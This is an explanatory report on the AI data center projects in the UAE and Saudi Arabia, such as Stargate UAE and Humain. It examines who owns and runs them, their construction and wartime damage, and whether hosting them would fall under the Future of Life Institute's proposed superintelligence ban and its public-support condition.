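# AI Data Centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia and the Demand for Public Support before Superintelligence

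## The public-support condition and why the Gulf is a hard case for it

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are oil-exporting Gulf monarchies without elected national governments. Both are building some of the largest AI data centers outside the United States. American firms supply the chips and are to be among the main users.

Over the same period, a campaign has grown against superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Data centers on this scale might help to produce it. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released a statement calling for a ban. Public support is one of the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban. That condition is awkward to apply in a country where the public does not choose its government, and it is unclear whether it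 applies to a country that hosts the machines for somebody else's model.

### The Statement and its signers

The single operative sentence of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". The definition of superintelligence given above comes from the statement's preamble, but the institute has not kept to it strictly. Its press release for the launch, since reposted as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), sets a noticeably lower bar of "most cognitive tasks".

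The signers are an unusually varied group. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did former Irish president Mary Robinson, an AI adviser to the Pope and several evangelical leaders. Bloomberg named Prince Harry first in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Within weeks the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the total at almost 65,000. The counter on the Statement's page has stood at 71,390, while the institute's list of open letters, in a version no older than March 2026, shows 134,015 beside the same title. Neither figure is strong evidence of public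 support, because people who disagree have no way to sign against the Statement.

Scientists are to judge the factual question of whether anyone can build superintelligence and keep it under control, while the public is to decide whether to permit it. Most people might still not want a system that experts agreed was perfectly safe, for instance because it would leave them without work. The ban is "not lifted before" both conditions are met, which makes them necessary for ending it but not sufficient. The burden falls on whoever wants to build superintelligence, so silence does not count as consent, and the ban stays in place where nobody has asked the public.

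Some signers care more about one condition than the other. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the Statement in Hardin's release as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which covers only the first condition. In the same release, Bengio wanted the public to have "a much stronger say" in decisions about the future. Bloomberg quoted the scientific condition in its opening paragraphs and left out the public-support condition.

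### What "strong public buy-in" leaves open

The public-support condition, the second half of the sentence, is three words long, and nobody has defined any of them. It is unclear, first, which public has to give its support. Hardin cites a poll of Americans to show that superintelligence lacks public support. In the same text, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, complains, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He then says that the institute did ask, but the people it asked were Americans. Treating Americans as humanity hardly matters in a press release, but it matters a great deal in the Gulf. Nobody needs to ask Emiratis or Saudis if the relevant public is American, but if it is humanity, their answers count as much as anyone's and someone has to find a way to get them.

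"Strong" also has no numerical threshold. In the institute's poll, 64 percent said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe. That result supports the first condition, but it doesn't show how many of the same people would want superintelligence once scientists did agree. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who was then the institute's president, drew a larger majority from the same poll, saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race". He seems to be counting everyone except the 5 percent who backed the present unregulated course.

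The Statement also does not specify how long public support must last, so it is unclear whether one favorable survey would be enough or support would have to continue through years of development. A government can gain and lose public support within a year, which is partly why elections exist. The Statement includes no way to restore the ban if support later falls, and restoring it might be pointless by then, because a superintelligence that already exists may be impossible to withdraw.

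It also matters who seeks the public's support, and how. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, remembers hearing colleagues there argue, "We need to sell the public on AGI", meaning AI of roughly human ability across the board. They feared that people would otherwise get angry and stop the work. It is unclear whether support counts if a company's advertising produces it, and a state that tightly controls its press could run the same campaign more thoroughly. *Crossed Wires*, a column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, goes beyond surveys and argues for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity, though it is hard to see who could hold one.

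Finally, nobody is responsible for deciding whether the public-support condition has been met, so a developer in a hurry could cite the most favorable poll and its opponents could cite the least favorable one. Scientific consensus is somewhat easier to judge, because the relevant population is known to be the researchers in a field, and surveys of them exist.

### Ball's objection, and the replies

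The best-known attack on the Statement came from Dean Ball, a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation who had earlier helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball argued on X that any concrete way of carrying out the Statement "would not feel nice to sign", according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who signed the Statement. Without global coordination, Ball argued, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes technically possible. Coordination tight enough to stop everyone would create an organization with essentially unchecked power, which he thought was worse. In his view, the Statement is comfortable to sign because it commits signers to neither option.

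Ball gave the details later, in a debate with Tegmark on Liron Shapira's podcast, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He argued that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that a definition wide enough to cover dangerous systems would also cover some he thinks beneficial, such as one that is better than any human at mathematics, coding and legal reasoning but has no tendency to seize control of anything. He also argued that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence before anyone can learn whether it is safe. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that, and it would then hold a monopoly.

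Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, answered that people may say what they value before they know how to secure it. He argued that a public statement lets everyone know that others share their worry, and that specific plans can come later. He also doubted that the machinery had to look the way Ball imagined, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark argued that campaigners against child labor were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to carry out, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about what superintelligence would be. Mowshowitz used Ball's own phrase to respond that building superintelligence shortly after it becomes possible does not feel like a nice policy to sign either, and he did not accept that the world has only those two choices.

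By the time of Shapira's debate, Tegmark was calling the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature", and he outlined how a law could work without defining superintelligence. He said it could list harms that society will not accept and require companies to satisfy independent experts beforehand, much as drug makers must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration.

This defense of the scientific condition has held up reasonably well, because plans did follow. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty with limits on computing and inspections of chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aguirre's *Statement*, published in September 2026 in response to that month's speeches at the United Nations, urged every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous work and shut out firms that fail basic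 safety requirements.

None of these proposals provides a way to apply the public-support condition. In Tegmark's scheme, experts weigh the benefits and harms without polling the people affected. Scher and colleagues describe a halt that lasts until superintelligence "can be developed safely", with no requirement for public support. None of Aguirre's four demands involves consulting the public. When the institute and its allies restated the ban in the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026, they changed the scientific condition slightly, from consensus that superintelligence "will be" developed safely to consensus that it "can be". They left "strong public buy-in" unchanged.

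One of Ball's arguments, although aimed at regulators, also bears on the second condition. He expected that if the nine Supreme Court justices had to vote on whether a useful, well-behaved new model was likely to take over the world, all nine would vote no. But if the panel also included union representatives and other interested groups, and the question was whether the model might be harmful in some broader sense, they might block it for fear of lost jobs. Tegmark agreed that the signers' reasons varied. Mullen worried about losing control, Bannon about workers living on handouts, and the religious leaders about human dignity. Such motives are a distraction in a safety test, but if the test is whether the public gives permission, people may refuse for any reason. Anyone who defends the public-support condition therefore has to accept that the outcome Ball calls a failure is what the condition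 is meant to allow.

### Chips in one country, the developer in another

How this applies to the Gulf depends on how companies make and run AI models. A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and large models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. In training, a program sets the weights by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting them repeatedly to improve its output. The result is a very large file. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can then run the model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference.

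Training and inference both need compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers that house them. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. An H100 chip, made by the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of them working at half that speed would reach 10²⁴ in a little over three weeks. The same chips can switch to inference the next day, and the change would be hard to detect from outside the building, so monitoring under the treaty draft begins with finding out whether a data center is doing training or inference.

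Engineers do not need to be near the chips for either process. They can send code and data over a network, start a training run from another continent and copy the weights home when it ends. Users can send their questions over a network too. Electricity, land and cooling are much harder to move, so companies put the chips where those are plentiful and the government is willing.

A single project therefore involves several parties with different powers. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides what to build, for example OpenAI. The operator runs the data center and may be a different firm. The host state is where the data center stands, and the home state is where the developer is incorporated, here mostly the United States. A host state can inspect the site or cut off the power, but without the model's weights and the people who understand them, it has little control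 over what the model becomes. A home state can regulate the developer wherever its chips are. The United States can also refuse an export license, which a seller needs to send controlled chips to a foreign buyer.

### Two monarchies and an American industry

In the debate with Tegmark, Ball said the future he fears most is a "rentier state", run by a small group that controls some powerful tool and lacks democratic legitimacy. He thinks licensing AI would make this future more likely. Political scientists have long used the same term for oil monarchies, which get more of their income from a resource than from taxes and so depend less on their citizens' consent. Some of the largest AI data centers are being built in states of roughly this kind.

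In a democracy, an election or a parliamentary vote would be at least a rough proxy for public support. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, rulers decide without national elections, and the leading AI companies are closely tied to them. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. Humain, a Saudi AI company founded in May 2025, belongs to the state's Public Investment Fund. When a ruler approves a data center, he is in effect approving his own project, and the public's view of it remains unknown.

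The condition may still be workable in the Gulf because the American companies that supply the chips and develop the models are subject to American law, and American voters elect the people who write it. Those voters could demand limits on what a developer does in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas. Their government currently shows little willingness to accept limits from abroad. Aguirre's statement records that at the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The institute has shown some interest in the region, advertising for a representative in the UAE in the newsletter that celebrated the first 65,000 signatures.

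What, if anything, would count as public support in the UAE or Saudi Arabia? Would the condition bind the host states, the companies, the companies' home governments, or all of them?

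## What is being built, who owns it and who uses it

Who controls the machines largely determines whom the public-support condition could bind. In Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital and largest emirate, that control is split among several parties. On May 15, 2025, U.S. President Donald Trump, who was visiting, and the UAE's president unveiled plans for the UAE-US AI Campus, with 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles of land. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. Nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, and the department expected American cloud companies to serve them from the campus with little network delay.

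Builders describe a data center by the electrical power it can draw, here measured in gigawatts, because power usually limits how many chips they can run. Each generation of chips does more computing per gigawatt. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, put the possible consumption of the full five-gigawatt campus at a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand.

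A week after the unveiling, six companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster inside the campus. They were G42, OpenAI, the American cloud company Oracle, Nvidia, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the network-equipment maker Cisco. The cluster is named after Stargate, the data center venture that OpenAI had launched in the United States that January. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister put the cluster's cost at more than $30 billion, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centers, estimates the cost at $37.9 billion in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* and expects the finished cluster to match the computing power of about two million H100 chips. At half speed, that many chips would take under 20 minutes to pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the treaty draft by Scher and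 colleagues.

News stories often treat the campus and the cluster as one project, which makes it sound further along than it is. Only the cluster has a publicly named main user. A G42 executive quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* described "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers (the few companies that run the world's largest clouds) about the other 4 gigawatts. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that Google and Microsoft were among the companies in advanced talks with G42.

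### Who holds which part in Abu Dhabi

G42, founded in 2018, is the UAE's main AI company. According to The Next Web, it holds the land and construction interests on behalf of the UAE government. Its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is constructing the buildings. G42 is paying for them, according to *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, an IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The electricity will come from nuclear, solar and gas plants, and state companies dominate the emirate's power supply.

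Sheikh Tahnoon, the president's brother, controls G42, which is building Stargate UAE. He also oversees Abu Dhabi's AI policy. The guest list for the Stargate UAE launch named him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of its council on artificial intelligence, which sets that policy.

Nvidia will supply the chips, its GB300 systems, but the partners have not announced who will own them. Epoch AI lists G42 as the "likely" owner and OpenAI as the user. It also notes reports that G42, Oracle or both may buy the chips that American export approvals allow. If Oracle bought them, an American company would own the most valuable equipment on Emirati land, and the host state's role would be closer to a landlord's.

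OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the launch notice on the Emirati president's website (mohamedbinzayed.ae). The Next Web reports that Oracle is to manage the cloud and OpenAI is to oversee training and inference. Cisco is to provide the network and its security. SoftBank is also a partner, but the companies did not say at the launch what it would do.

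The partners have described this division of labor differently to different audiences. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said at the launch that the project "sets a new standard for digital sovereignty", because every Emirati government agency and business could connect its data to the most advanced models. A week earlier, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that American companies would operate the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* quotes him counting this as progress toward "US AI dominance". The two descriptions are compatible if sovereignty means that Emirati institutions get good service at home, but much harder to reconcile if it means that the UAE decides what the computers are used for. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the computing power was "reserved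 for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and that both governments would help vet customers.

Emiratis and foreign residents will therefore mostly deal with the project as customers. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised to make the UAE the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide" and offered its tools to government, health care and schools. The company hopes to build similar projects with other governments under a wider program. It described that program as "rooted in democratic values" but did not explain how those values would apply to the UAE, whose citizens do not elect their rulers.

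MGX, an investment company chaired by Tahnoon, invests in AI infrastructure in the United States. Abu Dhabi set it up in 2024 with G42 and the state fund Mubadala as founding partners. MGX was not among the six companies that announced Stargate UAE, but it has invested in the original Stargate in the United States. Such investment was part of the bargain, and David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the UAE would fund AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE". In July 2026 a group that included MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock finished buying Aligned, an American data center company, at an enterprise value of $40 billion. Rahman (2026) reported in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* that the group would invest another $5 billion.

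Abu Dhabi has also invested in the developer itself through MGX, which bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024. By November 2026 OpenAI had signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, its sovereign investors and energy companies on energy, investment and public-sector uses of AI. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, added that funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A minority stake would give the host state a financial interest in OpenAI's success and give OpenAI another reason to keep its host content, but it would not let an Emirati fund choose what OpenAI trains.

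### How much of the campus exists

The 5-gigawatt plan has so far produced two buildings, intended for 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the total. Crews began clearing land for them in June 2025. That December, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, told a conference that more than 5,000 workers were on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete. According to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), he said the first 200 megawatts would be "in place and ready" by the third quarter of 2026.

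They were somewhat late by that standard. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that by June the forecast had moved to the end of the year, still within the partners' original promise of 2026. On December 8, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the two buildings were complete. Khazna was also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, a smaller emirate to the northeast. Epoch AI describes that data center as more than a year behind schedule.

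After a data center building is complete, engineers still have to install and connect tens of thousands of chips, then test them with the power and cooling under load. On November 18, three weeks before Nagraj's story, Epoch AI still put the cluster's capacity at 0 megawatts. Its timeline shows both buildings in operation on December 1, but that entry is a projection based partly on a satellite image from November 2025 and on progress in Ajman. It is not evidence that OpenAI is already running models in Abu Dhabi.

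If the first 200 megawatts start up as planned, Epoch AI expects them to provide as much computing power as about 253,000 H100 chips. The full gigawatt would provide eight times as much computing power for five times the electricity, because the later buildings would presumably hold newer chips. According to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*, a G42 spokesperson confirmed a date for the first 200 megawatts but had none for the rest of the cluster or the campus. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. This assumes that builders would start eight more buildings over several months from about December 2025, but Epoch AI's latest satellite image, taken before the war with Iran, showed no clear sign of them.

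### Saudi Arabia's larger gap between target and construction

Saudi Arabia has put almost all of its AI effort into one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025, the week of Trump's visit. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who governs the country day to day, chairs both the fund and the company. Humain is meant to cover every layer of AI, from data centers and cloud services to its own models, including an Arabic one called ALLaM.

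On November 1, 2026 the fund and Aramco, the national oil company, announced that Aramco had acquired 49 percent of Humain (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). The fund kept 51 percent. Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing equipment and other digital assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). Because the Saudi state owns nearly all of Aramco, the deal moved almost half of Humain from one part of the state to another and added little outside ownership. Control of Humain is simpler than in Abu Dhabi, where an American operator stands between the owner of the buildings and the models.

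Humain's targets are large and have changed. The company has spoken of more than 6 gigawatts in the longer run, while its shareholders, the fund and Aramco, gave a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 in their November announcement. They gave no figure for capacity already running, which readers would need to judge either target.

The clearest evidence of construction is at Oxagon, the industrial part of Neom, a state development on the Red Sea coast. Humain and DataVolt, a data center developer, have begun work there on 100 megawatts, which they expect to be available in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). This is part of a 360-megawatt phase of a campus that may eventually reach 1.5 gigawatts. Oxagon leases the land to DataVolt, and the Public Investment Fund owns both Neom and most of Humain.

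This is much less than was first announced. In February 2025, Neom and DataVolt agreed on a "first phase" of 1.5 gigawatts at Oxagon, to start operating by 2028 at a cost of about $5 billion. Now the whole campus is planned at 1.5 gigawatts, and a contractor is working on only a fifteenth of it, which is due in 2028.

The financing is also small compared with the target. In January 2026, Humain and the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, announced a framework for up to $1.2 billion toward 250 megawatts of data centers. By November, they had signed agreements for $667 million of that to pay for chips, substations and grid connections, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

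As a rough guide, Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, at $7.6 billion, or $38 million per megawatt with the chips included. At that price, 3 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion, and Aramco's cash and the $667 million together would pay for fewer than 90 megawatts. This comparison probably overstates the shortfall, since Humain can borrow more and some customers may bring their own chips, which account for much of the cost. But even if Humain had to find only a quarter of the total, it would need several times what these two deals provide.

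The named customers come mostly from abroad. Humain has announced arrangements with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, and with Together AI, an American company that rents out computing for AI. The first customer at Oxagon is Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, which has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the site is due to open in stages from the last quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than MEED's date. On the day of the Nebius announcement, Humain also expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

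Nebius and Together AI make it harder to tell who uses the machines, because they are cloud companies that rent chips to others. The developer who trains or runs a model in Saudi Arabia may be a customer of Humain's customer, incorporated in a third country. When the customer's name is secret, people outside the deal cannot tell which company to ask about its plans.

| | UAE: the campus and Stargate UAE | Saudi Arabia: Humain and Oxagon |
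|---|---|---|
| Main owner | G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed controls | Public Investment Fund 51 percent of Humain, Aramco 49 percent |
| Land | UAE government, through G42 | Neom's Oxagon, which leases it to DataVolt |
| Buildings | Khazna, a G42 company | Humain and DataVolt |
| Chips | Nvidia supplies them; G42 is the likely owner | Nvidia is a supplier; Humain is borrowing to buy chips |
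| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain with DataVolt at Oxagon |
| Users | OpenAI; no confirmed tenant for the other 4 gigawatts | Nebius at Oxagon (preliminary); xAI, AWS, Together AI and an unnamed American customer in other deals |
| Announced | 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE | 3 gigawatts by 2030, more than 6 in the longer run; 1.5 of them possible at Oxagon |
| Under construction | First phase of Stargate UAE; no firm date beyond 200 megawatts | 100 megawatts at Oxagon, for 2028 |
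| Finished | Two buildings for 200 megawatts, December 2026 | Nothing yet at Oxagon |
| Running | 0 megawatts on November 18, 2026, according to Epoch AI | Nothing yet at Oxagon; no total for Humain in its owners' November announcement |

### The strikes of 2026 and the redesign

The war that began on February 28, 2026, with a joint American and Israeli campaign against Iran, changed the outlook for all of these sites. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), AWS reported structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from firefighting.

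AWS groups its data centers into separate zones so that others can take over when one fails. These strikes knocked out two of the three zones in its UAE region for more than 24 hours, disrupting banks, payment processors and ride-hailing services across the Gulf. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but these don't stop drones. The Next Web called the strikes the first deliberate attack by a state on commercial data centers during a military campaign.

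Chan's early assessment that the disruption looked "localized and limited" did not hold up well. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region for a second time on the night of March 23, according to The National's live coverage of the war (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* dates the last reported strike to early April. At the end of April, during a ceasefire, Amazon still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Service in the region had not returned to normal by September.

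Iran also threatened the AI projects directly. Around the beginning of April, its Revolutionary Guard named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets". The list included G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, four of the six partners in Stargate UAE, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). On April 3 a Guard general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video showing the Stargate site from above and promised its "complete and utter annihilation" if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. No attack on the site has been reported since. On April 2 Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai's media office denied it.

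The video mattered partly because it gave away the exact site, which the partners had not made public. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that it lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Putting the country's most valuable computers near a foreign military base may once have seemed like a way to protect them, but the base had itself come under attack.

In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising the plan, citing six people, including an American official and a Western diplomat (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and some underground construction. For the most sensitive data, such as the military's, they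 had looked at building inside mountains, which are mainly in the northern and eastern emirates.

G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned", and that the details were "subject to continuous review" in line with the security standards for infrastructure of this size. That reply did not deny any particular change, and its second part is consistent with nearly everything in the Reuters story. OpenAI spoke of "good progress" and did not address the redesign. Since the sources were anonymous and Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a decision, dispersal is best treated as a likely plan whose effect on cost and timing is unknown.

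The talk of military data suggests that planners have the Emirati state in mind as a user, alongside the American cloud companies for which the two governments had reserved the campus. Building at mountain sites in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah would require the agreement of other ruling families, because each emirate has its own ruler and controls its own land. It would also mean that more residents live near a possible target.

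The sources expected the first phase to go ahead at its current site, with added protection against air attack. Dispersal would mainly affect the other 4 gigawatts, which still have no confirmed tenants or completion date. Some tenants may now be harder to find. An analyst quoted by The Next Web asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the region if a $5,000 drone could destroy it.

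## Whether hosting computers counts as developing superintelligence

The Statement would prohibit only "development", so it would restrict data center hosts only if hosting counts as development. In ordinary speech it does not. The owner of a laboratory building does not develop the drugs that a tenant invents there, and few people would say that Abu Dhabi develops ChatGPT by selling it electricity. On this narrow reading, the ban applies to OpenAI but not to the UAE. However, a ban meant to keep something from existing has to apply to the people who can prevent it, and a training run needs a building, chips and money as well as engineers. On a wider reading, a host that knowingly supplies any of these takes part in development.

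The choice between the readings depends partly on whether the developer could continue without the host and whether the host could stop the work. Both vary with what the host contributes, which may be land and power, chips, day-to-day operation, finance, or the training itself.

### Five ways of taking part

Land and electricity are the easiest to replace. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026. That was around 15 gigawatts, and the group expected 50 by 2028. All of Stargate UAE would add 2 percent to the 2028 figure. OpenAI would lose some time if Abu Dhabi withdrew, but it could continue. The UAE's main attraction was speed, though the advantage was small. Connecting a 100-megawatt data center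 took about 22 months there before the war, compared with two years in the United States, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

A host can cut the power, but engineers save copies of a model at short intervals during training, so they rarely lose much. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes how a university institute in Abu Dhabi trained the UAE's most capable models. In a run of 450,000 steps, the team saved a copy about every 250 steps and sent finished copies to Amazon's cloud storage. A developer who did the same would lose less than a thousandth of the run in a blackout and could resume in any country with enough free chips.

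Owning the chips gives a host somewhat more power. An owner can decline to renew a lease, rent to a rival or train a model itself, and the developer would struggle to replace the chips because they are expensive and scarce. G42, the likely owner in Abu Dhabi, may have this power, but it probably couldn't use it quickly, since OpenAI will presumably have a contract for several years.

Apart from the developer, the operator can best see what the machines are doing, and it can stop one job while the others continue. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that someone could divert the chips' computing power remotely even while the hardware stayed physically secure. The UAE gave up the role that would have let it enforce a ban most easily when it left the operation of Stargate UAE to OpenAI and Oracle. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has kept more of this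 role.

The Gulf states, and Abu Dhabi in particular, may do more to bring about superintelligence by investing in American companies than by hosting data centers. Alexander notes that even the largest companies are struggling to raise enough money and are borrowing heavily, whereas the Gulf states sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024. No single investor is indispensable, however, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta alone planned capital spending of $650 billion for 2026. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that owns a stake in OpenAI, is aiming for a portfolio of $100 billion. If all of it went into data centers at Epoch AI's estimated price for Stargate UAE, it would pay for about 2.6 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of that cluster. Abu Dhabi would still have little power to stop the companies, because a minority shareholder can refuse to join the next funding round but cannot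 recover money already spent on chips.

Training a model is development by anyone's definition, since whoever does it chooses the data, the methods and the moment to stop.

That the developer would otherwise go elsewhere is a weaker excuse for a host than it seems, because every host can truthfully say it, and if they all act on it, none will refuse. It also doesn't excuse a host that wants superintelligence to be built. An unnamed foreign official told CSIS researchers that several Emirati leaders were "true believers" in AGI, and that Sheikh Tahnoon expected AI to be able to do any human job in the near future. This is one person's account, and Tahnoon had not said so publicly when the researchers wrote in early 2025. If it is right, Abu Dhabi is closer to a partner in the project than to an indifferent landlord.

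### How quickly hosted chips could train a large model

Proposed limits on AI often depend on the size of a training run, so the computing capacity of Gulf data centers matters. In November 2025 the United States approved 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each of G42 and Humain. According to Just Security, that is enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country.

"GB300" can mean either a module with two AI processors and one general-purpose processor, or a single AI processor. The calculation here assumes the single processor, which is more likely given the power available. A hundred megawatts divided by 35,000 units is about 2.9 kilowatts per unit. One AI processor draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, so two would leave almost nothing for cooling and networking.

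Each processor can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision most common in training. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and 40 percent of the maximum is a reasonable speed for a large run. Together they would manage:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, would take about eight hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply, would take 33 days. If each unit contained two processors, the times would be half as long.

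Real training runs take longer because of failures. The K2 Team had to return its largest model to an earlier saved copy 40 times during the main stage of training, once discarding more than 4,000 steps. But the finished Stargate UAE cluster would be far faster. It could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day and a half, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its computing power and the same 40 percent utilization. An inspector who came once a month could miss the run entirely, and a government that wanted to know whether its public supported the run would have to ask before it began.

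There is no set number of FLOP at which a model becomes superintelligent, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could easily fall short. The calculation still shows that the Gulf sites are large enough to matter.

### Why inference may count as well

The Emirati campus is advertised as serving users in the region, which is inference, and a host could argue that running a finished model does not develop anything. This argument was stronger when companies trained models almost entirely on text written by people.

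Training AI models now involves inference. The K2 Team trained its own models partly on roughly 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that models had generated through inference. The team later used inference to have its largest model attempt tasks such as searching the web and dealing with a simulated user. A program scored each attempt, and the team adjusted the model's weights to favor what had worked.

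AI models also do a growing share of the research behind their successors. Alexander argues that AI agents have begun to match human programmers, and that this will make the models improve faster "in a recursive loop". He reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that AI already did most of the coding at his company.

By a rough estimate, the same 35,000 chips in a Gulf data center could supply this labor by running about 44,000 copies of a large model at once, day and night. This assumes that the model needs 10¹² operations to write one token, that each copy writes 100 tokens a second, and that the chips reach only 5 percent of their maximum speed, because they often wait for data from memory during inference. How much these copies would speed up research depends on the quality of their ideas and on how many other chips are free to test them.

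Still, it makes more sense to judge inference by what its output is for than to count all of it as development. A company that runs thousands of agents to design its next model is developing that model wherever the chips are. If all inference counted, a hospital in Dubai that used ChatGPT to draft letters would also be developing superintelligence, and the term would be too broad to be useful. This distinction is hard to enforce because both kinds of work are inference, and an operator may know little more than the customer's name.

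Ordinary inference in the Gulf can also help a developer indirectly. When OpenAI answers users' questions from Abu Dhabi, it frees chips in Texas for training, so a host that allowed only inference might still speed up the development of superintelligence. But by that reasoning, anyone who eased the chip shortage would count as a developer, which is too broad a definition.

### What the two states train themselves

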